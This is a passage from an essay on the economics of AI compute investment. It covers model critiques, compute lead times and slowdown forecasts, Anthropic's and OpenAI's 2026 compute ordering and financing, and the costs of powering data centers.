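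One candidate is competition. Lowering the returns to research barely changed 2025 investment in the model, but that test didn't change the returns on chips, which presumably receive most of the money. If AI companies competed hard enough, customers would receive most of the benefit and the owners of compute might not recover their costs. The model can't show this because it has no separate companies, prices or profits. Competition could also increase spending. An economist reviewing the model for Epoch AI noted that companies in a winner-take-all market may overinvest early to improve their chances of a monopoly.

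The same reviewer objected, more basically, that the planner's calculation includes no harms. AI research could contribute to loss of control over weapons, to biological hazards and to political instability, and the companies that pay for the research don't pay for that damage. The reviewer therefore said it wasn't obvious that the world invests too little in AI research, and thought slowing down might be good for society. Potlogea and Ho agree that harms should count against the case for more investment, but they don't estimate how much. This omission is serious for anyone using the model to decide what society should spend, because in the model earlier automation is always better, and the planner goes slower only to save money or to let people consume more now.

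Other objections concern how quickly AI would become useful. In the model, software can do physical work without robots, training data never runs short, and businesses adopt new technology without delay. Correcting any of these assumptions would make early spending less valuable. The reviewer also doubted that a single fixed number, ρ, could describe how human and AI work fit together, since an AI system that helps experienced workers today might supervise or replace them later.

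Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was far too cautious. He wrote in a review that it makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI systems that are faster or better than people. Such systems might speed up research or the construction of chip factories. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He had spent only about three hours on the paper and wasn't always sure what the model could represent.

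Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism from both sides supports a moderate position, and that their main conclusion survives many of the changes skeptics want. When they ran the model with uncertain investors, lower returns to research and workers who can't change jobs, world output still grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. But the two sets of criticisms don't cancel out, because they apply to different periods. Greenblatt is mostly concerned with what happens once AI surpasses people, while robots, data and slow adoption matter in the years before that, when investors have to decide whether to pay. The results are reasonable evidence that spending far more than today could be worthwhile if compute leads to full automation, but poor evidence that any particular amount is right.

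### Why investors build in steps

Edelman and Ho argue that investors won't commit trillions of dollars at once to something so uncertain. They expect an AI company to expand its compute perhaps tenfold, release products, see how much money the products make, and only then decide whether to expand again. Each expansion gives the company what economists call a real option, the right but not the obligation to make the next expansion. If AI turns out to be unprofitable, a tenfold expansion wastes about a hundredth as much money as a thousandfold one.

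Larger expansions also have longer lead times. A small AI company can rent chips from a cloud provider within days, but a very large one needs so many that manufacturers have to build new factories. Edelman and Ho measure lead time from the plan for a new AI model to its release and estimate how much each constraint contributes.

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
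|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion is four tenfold increases and adds four to five years, or about a year per increase. Some of the estimates are somewhat low. Meta's Hyperion data center, for example, has an expected lead time of four to five years, but Edelman and Ho assume that companies can usually build very large sites in phases and work on several buildings at once.

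Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold each year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach that amount in about 2035.

A five-year delay makes sense if each expansion has to wait for the one before, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. Suppose the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year and each later one takes about four months longer than the last, so that expansions take about a year longer for every tenfold increase. OpenAI needs slightly more than five of these 2.2-fold increases, which would take a little over nine years, instead of a little over five if each took a year.

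The forecast is sensitive to how much extra time each tenfold increase adds. Edelman and Ho's best guess is a year, but elsewhere in the same post they give eight months, and they say four is plausible. In the rough calculation above, eight months would move the trillion-dollar date to about 2033 and four months to about 2032.

Edelman and Ho also acknowledge ways around the problem. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes about two years. A government could pay to speed up construction, companies could apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually build faster than people. Investors might not need to wait for revenue if tests of AI systems became good enough to predict it. Even if its total compute grew more slowly, a company could keep increasing its largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or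 two by taking compute from other uses. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but they are less sure how large it will be.

### Spending in 2026

Spending has accelerated so far. Capital spending by the same five companies grew by about a third a year between 2020 and 2025 and is on course to roughly double in 2026. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies slower growth of up to about 45%, though it may not cover exactly the same companies.

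This doesn't refute Edelman and Ho. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's compute would still have grown 2.2-fold in the first year, and the next increase would take only four months longer, so a slowdown would hardly be visible before 2027. Their forecast was also for one company's total stock of compute, while the capital spending figures cover everything that several companies buy in a year. The industry could spend a trillion dollars in 2027 without any AI developer having a trillion dollars' worth of chips.

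The way companies paid for the expansion is harder to reconcile with the idea that investors are cautious. Google, Meta and Amazon are now spending more cash than they bring in. With lead times of one to three years, they expanded again before many of the sites they started in 2025 could have earned any money. Delays by Microsoft's suppliers are better evidence for the effect of lead times, though they lowered the company's 2026 forecast by only about 3%.

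### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to AI progress. They measure progress by METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate. Their model has two equations:

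Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, developers can lengthen the horizon with more training compute or better algorithms. In the second, they improve algorithms by running experiments. λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

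Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of the horizon in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. By the paper's estimates, ten times more training compute would by itself multiply the horizon by about 2.8. If experimental compute also increased tenfold, the better algorithms it eventually produced would bring the total increase to nearly eightfold.

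Whitfill and colleagues checked the theory against two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, each doubling of compute should multiply the horizon by the same factor in both families. A single factor explained about 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. But Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive, most of the horizons were inferred from other tests, and gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

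They then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. If compute kept growing at its old rate, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, this happens in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If the leveling-off for large models is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability slip by seven years instead of two.

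Newer measurements make the 2029 and 2033 dates look late. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If a similar pace continued, AI would manage month-long tasks before OpenAI's growth was due to slow, and the slowdown would delay only harder milestones.

The larger uncertainty is whether compute is what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is, which rules out a runaway process in which automated researchers keep improving algorithms without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Automated researchers could make more difference because their numbers can grow much faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this may already have begun. Automated researchers still need chips to run on and to test their ideas, but a fall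 in spending in 2028 would matter much less if they had already made most of the necessary discoveries.

As long as compute remains a constraint, a timeline is partly a forecast of investment. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 because compute will keep growing would have to push that date back if they also expected financing to run out in 2027. Expectations can also change the date, because investors who believe AGI is near fund the compute that brings it closer, and if they lose confidence, they spend less and delay it.

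Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the chance of AGI arriving at the end of the $41 billion campus's second year is 15% if the industry keeps investing and 5% if it pulls back. The campus has an expected gain of about $4.4 billion in the first case and an expected loss of about $2.6 billion in the second. Less competition from new campuses might reduce that loss. But if a lender had financed twenty such campuses, the pullback would make them all bad investments at the same time.

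## Buying compute before the revenue exists

AI developers have to order compute a year or two before they know how much of it customers will pay for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has explained in unusual detail how he decides how much to order. He expects extremely capable AI very soon, but he won't buy compute as though its arrival were certain.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners and can do the digital work people do today. In February, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why someone who believed this wasn't buying the biggest data center he could get. Amodei replied that he was at least 95% sure such AI would arrive within ten years, but had only a hunch, at about 50/50,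 that it would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three.

### When AI can do the work and when customers pay for it

Amodei is less sure about the revenue lag, the time between a capability existing and customers paying for it at scale. He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the country of geniuses. He could imagine a lag of five years but was skeptical it would be that long.

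A compute buyer has to add the two uncertainties together. If the capability arrived in February 2027 and the lag was one year, the trillions in revenue would arrive in early 2028. If it arrived in February 2028 and the lag was five years, they would arrive in 2033. Amodei's range is narrower. He finds it hard to see the industry not earning trillions before 2030, so he apparently gives the five-year lag very little weight.

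He expects a lag because the most valuable uses of AI involve slow steps outside the data center. An AI system might invent a cure quickly, but someone still has to test it, manufacture it and get it past regulators. The first COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and polio still exists decades after scientists developed a vaccine.

Patel objected that if established companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the AI developer could put them to work on AI research. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns, so each additional dollar of training compute improves a model by less. Research also brings in no money to pay for cloud computing until customers buy the resulting model, so using the geniuses this way shortens the wait for better AI more than the wait for revenue.

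### The trillion-dollar order

Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $10 billion at the end of 2025, roughly ten times what it was a year earlier. It would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027 if it kept growing tenfold a year, or $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year.

Amodei imagined ordering $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. He said nothing could save the company if revenue came to only $800 billion, which would leave it $200 billion short in the first year alone.

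The table shows what would happen in 2028 if revenue kept growing at the same rate all year. It ignores every cost except compute.

| Revenue growth | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Revenue during 2028 | Shortfall in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | About $620 billion | About $380 billion |
| Tenfold a year, after a year of no growth | $100 billion | About $390 billion | About $610 billion |

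In all three cases, the run rate reaches $1 trillion by the end of 2028. A company on either of the slower paths would have correctly predicted how much compute its customers would eventually want, but would have gone bankrupt before demand reached that level. Even the smaller shortfall is far more than the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised in total by June 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes that figure from the prospectus for the company's share sale.

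Patel objected that Anthropic was buying compute as if it expected trillions in revenue to be ten years away. Amodei responded with an estimate for the whole industry, which he said was building 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and tripling that amount each year. At his rough cost of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts in 2028 would cost $1–1.5 trillion a year, and 300 gigawatts in 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion. He therefore thinks the industry is building for short timelines, even though his own company can't bet everything on them.

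Patel's observation still matters to anyone trying to infer a company's beliefs from its spending. A company that can't survive a bad year has to prepare for one, however unlikely it thinks that is. Its orders may therefore look much like those of a company that expects AGI a decade later than it does.

### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Operations researchers call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a person who buys newspapers in the morning without knowing how many will sell. Running one paper short costs the vendor the profit on a sale, and having one left over costs what the vendor paid for it. The vendor should keep adding papers to the order as long as

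(cost of shortage) × P(D > Q) > (cost of excess) × P(D ≤ Q)

where D is demand and Q is the number of papers ordered so far. The best order is the one at which the two sides are equal, which gives

P(D ≤ Q) = cost of shortage / (cost of shortage + cost of excess)

The left side is the probability that demand is no higher than the order, Q. The vendor should order the median demand if a shortage and an excess cost the same, and more than that if a shortage costs more.

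Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of an AI developer's finances that can be used to calculate the costs of buying too little compute and too much. The developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it for training, and earns $150 billion by serving customers with the other half. Each dollar of customer compute therefore brings in $3. Buying a dollar too little loses $2 in profit, while buying a dollar too much wastes $1. Dividing $2 by the sum of the two costs gives 2/3, so the developer should buy enough compute to meet demand in 67% of cases.

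Beliefs about AGI affect the order by changing how likely the developer thinks each level of demand is. Suppose revenue can only grow fivefold or tenfold. By this rule, the developer should order enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue if the chance of tenfold growth is more than one in three. Patel's question was therefore a good one, because a developer that saw even odds of tenfold growth and cared only about average profit should place the larger order. But it would have a 50% chance of losing a great deal of money, and the rule assumes it can afford that loss.

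### How the risk of bankruptcy shrinks the order

Suppose, with invented numbers, that next year's demand for customer compute is equally likely to be anything from $20 billion to $80 billion. The developer also pays $50 billion for research compute, and each dollar of customer compute it uses still earns $3. By the newsvendor rule, it should order $60 billion of customer compute, for a total bill of $110 billion.

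A company with $100 billion in cash can place this order safely, because even the lowest demand would bring in $60 billion. A startup with $20 billion in cash would have a one-in-six chance of going bankrupt, because if demand came in below $30 billion, its revenue and cash together would be less than its bill.

Amodei describes a stricter rule for his own company in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* (2025). He says Anthropic wants to buy only as much compute as it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario. In the example, the 10th percentile of demand is $26 billion of compute, which would bring in $78 billion in revenue. With its $20 billion in cash, the startup could pay $98 billion, so it could order $48 billion of customer compute. This is nearly twice the 10th percentile of demand, because high margins and cash let a company pay for compute it doesn't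 use.

| Customer compute ordered | Chance of running short | Startup's chance of bankruptcy | Average profit, before any cost of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 33% | 17% | $30 billion |
| $48 billion | 53% | 10% | $26.4 billion |
| $30 billion | 83% | 0% | $7.5 billion |

Reducing the order from $60 billion to $48 billion costs the startup $3.6 billion in average profit and lowers its chance of bankruptcy by nearly 7 percentage points. The smaller order is better if bankruptcy would destroy more than $54 billion of value. If bankruptcy would destroy more than $270 billion, the startup should order only $30 billion, which carries no risk of bankruptcy.

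That last result is probably too cautious. A company whose demand has just collapsed has less value left to lose, and it may be able to raise money or renegotiate its contracts. Once the startup's $20 billion is gone, cloud companies and lenders bear the rest of the loss, so a startup with little value to protect might sensibly order too much compute.

### The case that building too little is worse

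Executives at three of Anthropic's rivals have argued that building too little is riskier than building too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater for Alphabet than the risk of overinvesting, because the company could find other uses for the infrastructure. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. He argued that a company that built for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it arrived in three. In November 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that having too little would do more harm.

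OpenAI apparently still thinks so. In September 2026, a person familiar with its figures said that the company felt very short of compute, according to a New York Times report relayed by 鲍 and 张, in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. (The person was unnamed, and a company that is raising money benefits from the impression that demand exceeds supply.)

These executives could accept the newsvendor rule but dispute the costs in Amodei's example. A shortage may cost a developer much more than the missed sale. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that customers who can't get enough compute from one developer will take their business elsewhere. To use invented figures, if each missing dollar of compute cost $2 in profit now and another $7 in business later, the developer should order enough to meet demand in 90% of cases.

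A developer may also lose less than the full price of compute its customers don't use. Amodei himself says that when demand is lower than expected, a developer has more compute for research and trains stronger models. If research recovered half the compute's value, the original answer of 67% would rise to 80%. Including the higher cost of a shortage as well would raise it to 95%.

The two mistakes also last for different lengths of time. In both slower cases in the trillion-dollar example, demand caught up with the order within a year, so a rich enough company would have lost a year of payments and then had the compute it needed. A company that ordered too little would have to wait for someone to build more. If AGI arrived in the meantime, the company would be short of compute when compute was most valuable, and competitors could use their own AI researchers to get further ahead. Amodei asked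 whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute was much better than spending $300 billion, and Patel replied that it was, if a competitor was spending $1 trillion.

This argument is strong for a company that can survive buying too early. Pichai and Zuckerberg run businesses with large advertising revenues, although Google, Meta and Amazon together spent more than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI lacks that protection. It was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It was also trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. Even if Altman is right that a shortage is both more likely and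 more harmful than a modest excess, OpenAI could still be ordering more than it can safely pay for.

### Anthropic runs short

Anthropic expected tenfold growth in 2026. In the first quarter, usage roughly tripled, an annualized growth rate of 80-fold. The revenue run rate passed $30 billion in early April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Revenue Explodes to $30Bn as Enterprise Demand for Claude Triples* (2026). By October 31, it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Steady tenfold annual growth would have brought it to about $61 billion by then, and fivefold growth to about $34 billion.

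Compute grew much more slowly. *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026. Axios reported that by April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages.

Anthropic signed a deal with Google and Broadcom that month for several gigawatts of new capacity, but none of it would come online until 2027. To get more compute in 2026, the company had to find capacity that someone else had already built. In May, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). By October, it had expanded the deal and would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to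 humanity* (2026).

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses Anthropic's updated prospectus to estimate what buying compute late cost the company. In the third quarter, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, about half its compute bill, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

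Amodei had told Patel that an AI developer makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it, because it buys compute in advance. By that reasoning, Anthropic's second-quarter profit was partly a sign that it had ordered too little compute. But its third-quarter loss also came from ordering too little, because it was now paying extra to catch up.

Amodei also said that research gets less compute when demand is unexpectedly high. But training, research and internal use still took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Unless the chips used for that work were unsuitable for serving customers, Anthropic chose not to relieve more of the shortage by doing less research.

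Developers may not always be able to buy compute late. SpaceX could rent out its chips because it had more than its own AI models needed at the time. If every developer had followed Amodei's rule, there might have been little spare compute to rent at any price. Anthropic's caution therefore hurt it less than it would have in an industry where everyone was cautious.

### Whether Anthropic can pay for what it has ordered

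By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and expected $451.6 billion of this to fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it owed $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30. That was less than a year's revenue at the October run rate, and about half of the $131.8 billion Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale and a private placement then raised $107.3 billion, though some of that may have gone to selling shareholders.

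The years after 2027 are riskier. If revenue stayed at the October level, it would total about $340 billion by the end of 2030. With the cash and all the new money added, Anthropic would have nearly $580 billion to cover the $451.6 billion for compute, as well as salaries and other expenses. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic would have about $410 billion, which isn't enough for the compute alone. Whether the orders satisfy Amodei's 10th-percentile rule therefore depends largely on how likely such a fall is.

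Revenue could fall quickly. Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's commitments are much firmer. About 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The newer total is somewhat more flexible, since $213.8 billion of it can be terminated or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding financing. But if a supplier can't find financing, Anthropic might be short of compute when demand is strong.

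### OpenAI's plan keeps growing

OpenAI has publicly changed its plans several times. In November 2025, Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The second figure covers fewer years, so OpenAI didn't necessarily cut its plans by more than half.

In July, OpenAI raised the 2030 figure to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month put compute spending at $856 billion, even though OpenAI had improved its cash-burn forecast to $278 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two July figures may count different things, since later reports still used $750 billion.

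OpenAI may not be committed to all of this planned spending. The investment firm Bernstein put OpenAI's disclosed contracts at $614 billion by 2030, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Bernstein assumed that every project would go ahead on schedule, so delays or cancellations would lower the total. OpenAI may therefore be able to hold back $136 billion or more of its planned spending if revenue disappoints.

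OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, CNA reported. Its figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın gelir beklentisinde 20 milyar dolarlık düşüş*, Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI hadn't yet done so. Even so, OpenAI's plan depends much more on continued fundraising than Anthropic's. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to Zvi.

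### What one year can show about a decision

Anthropic ran short of compute and had to pay extra, but this doesn't show that Amodei should have ordered more, because a sensible, cautious plan would often lead to a shortage. In the invented example above, a company that orders the right amount by the newsvendor rule still runs short in one year out of three, and a startup that follows the 10th-percentile rule runs short in more than half of all years.

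The size of the surprise is better evidence about Anthropic's forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that demand this high had a 10% chance if the forecast was sound and a 40% chance if it was too pessimistic. Someone who had thought the forecast equally likely to be sound or too pessimistic would now be 80% sure that it was too pessimistic.

One good year is weak evidence about a developer's risk of bankruptcy. Suppose a developer's orders give it either a 2% or a 20% chance of going bankrupt each year, and an outsider thinks both equally likely. If the developer survives the year, the outsider should lower the probability of the 20% figure only from 50% to 45%, because even a reckless company usually survives a single year. OpenAI's survival through 2026 is therefore weak evidence that its orders were prudent. Anthropic's survival adds little, because the same boom in demand helped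 both companies.

It is also too early to judge the order that Amodei refused to place, because the compute would have arrived at the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If its run rate kept growing at that pace, it would reach about $480 billion by the end of 2027, but the company has warned investors that it expects growth to slow. Even after a year in which demand beat its expectations, Anthropic would probably still have been unable to pay for $1 trillion a year of compute.

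## Paying more to get electricity sooner

The opening date of a new data center often depends on when it can get power rather than on how fast crews can build it. Companies usually build a data center in one to two years, but the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the wait for a grid connection at five to ten years in many places. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and large gas turbines take about five.

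Before connecting a large customer, a grid operator has to study whether the new load would destabilize the network, and it may have to build new lines. Developers slow this process by applying in several places at once. In Texas, requests from large customers rose from 56 gigawatts in September 2024 to 205 gigawatts about a year later (The Texas Tribune, 2025), though many of those projects may never be built. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that Texas had approved barely more than a gigawatt in the previous 12 months. In Ohio, one utility had 35 gigawatts of requests in mid-2024, 68% of them from developers who didn't yet control the land.

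New power plants also have to queue. Their median wait was 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association. In PJM, the grid region that covers 13 states and Washington, DC, the average time from application to operation exceeded eight years, according to an analysis cited by Quartz (2026). But Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026 and that the national queue for power plants shrank by 3.5%, though it still held 1,919 gigawatts.

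### Five ways to power a campus

| Source of power | Wait | Cost per megawatt-hour | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | From $60 in the cheapest US states | Decades |
| On-site gas | Weeks if rented; 1–3 years for new engines and small turbines; 5 years or more for large turbines | Above typical grid prices in much of the US; $180–220 with less reliable turbines | Engines need a major overhaul after 7.5–10 years |
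| Solar with batteries and gas backup | Avoids the grid queue, but the site needs a lot of land | About $18 less than the grid on optimistic assumptions | About 20 years |
| Restarted nuclear plant | About 3 years | Set by private contract | Contracts of up to 20 years |
| New small reactor | First units around 2030 | Unproven | Decades |

On-site gas costs more than the grid mainly because a single plant has to be as reliable as a whole network. Gas turbines are available for only 85–95% of the year, so a one-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbine capacity, according to the IEA. The owner pays for the spare turbines even when they are idle.

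Generating power on site isn't always a faster way to get electricity. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the first available slots for new turbines are now past 2030. Someone who wants a turbine sooner can buy another company's place in line. In one such sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the factory price, or 46% more with all costs included. Many developers have switched to piston engines, which more manufacturers can make.

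Results have varied widely at two campuses built for OpenAI. OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3-gigawatt gas plant for a Texas site in October 2025, and by September 2026 the site was about to start running on more than five hundred engines. In New Mexico, the developer of Oracle's Project Jupiter applied in November 2025 for permits to run gas turbines. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. The state's supreme court then paused the new permit proceeding, and the gas pipeline missed its August 2026 opening date. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

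Forecasts for on-site gas depend on how many projects end up like the one in New Mexico. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for AI sites. The June post *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) predicts that by 2028 over half of each year's new US data centers will use on-site power. Both groups work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about this market. The IEA expects only 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030. It used satellite images to follow 50 gigawatts of planned plants, and in February 2026 construction had not begun on three quarters of that capacity.

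Solar power needs no pipeline and avoids most air permits. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data center on Earth would cost $37.6 billion over five years on grid power, $36.8 billion with solar and gas backup, and $42.5 billion with solar and enough batteries to do without gas. Each total includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware. If the site runs continuously, the battery version costs about $112 more per megawatt-hour than the grid. The totals spread the cost of the solar panels and buildings over 20 years and include only five years' share. A builder who doubts that anyone will want the site after five years should count more of that cost.

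Restarting a closed reactor is quicker than building one, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a closed 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. As of April 2026, the reactor's owner, Constellation, was aiming to restart it in 2027.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days without waiting for a grid connection or newly manufactured turbines. According to Pandey and colleagues, it rented 16-megawatt turbines small enough to move by truck, along with 34 truck-mounted gas engines. The site had more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines at first, and xAI scaled them down once a 150-megawatt grid connection was ready. Developers call this arrangement bridge power.

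Bridge power suited AI training because training runs can tolerate interruptions, so xAI needed fewer spare generators. But thousands of chips working in step made demand jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI had to add 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the load.

Gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. After opposition in Memphis, xAI put the power plant for its second data center, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to SemiAnalysis. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity.

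The legal dispute is about the temporary period. Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay at a site for less than 12 months, but Holbrook and colleagues say the exemption doesn't cover turbines of any significant size. Mississippi instead exempted xAI's trailer-mounted turbines under a state rule, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court.

Generating 1.2 gigawatts all year would emit about 1,160 tons of nitrogen oxides, at the rate Holbrook and colleagues use to illustrate a plant with pollution controls. Federal rules require a full review, including a study of the effect on local air, for any plant that could emit more than 250 tons. Regulators can take up to a year to decide once an application is complete, so starting without a permit may have saved xAI many months. But people nearby breathed the emissions before regulators had approved any limits on them. The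 premium xAI paid to open early doesn't include that harm.

xAI seems to have benefited from building quickly. It installed about 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months, while SemiAnalysis says that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to do the same. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, later rented spare compute to Anthropic when Anthropic ran short.

### What a faster opening is worth

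Suppose on-site power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, and a one-gigawatt data center uses it continuously. A year has 8,760 hours, so the extra cost is

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $40 ≈ $350 million a year

or about $1.75 billion over five years. If the site earns $10 billion a year, the premium equals about two months of revenue. The $40 and the $10 billion are both invented. With the less reliable turbines in the table, power would cost $120–160 more than the cheapest grid electricity, and the premium would equal six to eight months of revenue.

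The revenue figure may be too low. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud could earn $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. By August 2026, large amounts of compute available soon rented for up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, according to SemiAnalysis. At that price, a $1.75 billion premium equals 13 days of revenue.

Holbrook and colleagues go further and say an AI developer could pay off a $5 billion power plant with 20 days of revenue. They assume that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year from serving customers. Anthropic's October revenue run rate works out to only about $16 billion for each gigawatt it was expected to have in 2026, partly because most of its compute goes to research. They also count all the revenue toward paying for the plant, although the site couldn't earn anything without its chips.

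Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, of which new power infrastructure is only $0.4 billion, or about 5%. The rest of the investment can't earn anything until the power arrives.

The $40 premium is based on the gas plant running for many years. If the campus moves to the grid after two years, the owner has to recover the plant's cost from far less electricity, unless the plant replaces diesel generators as backup or the owner can sell it. Machines that fit on a truck are easier to sell, and renting them avoids the problem.

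### When a month's delay costs a month's revenue

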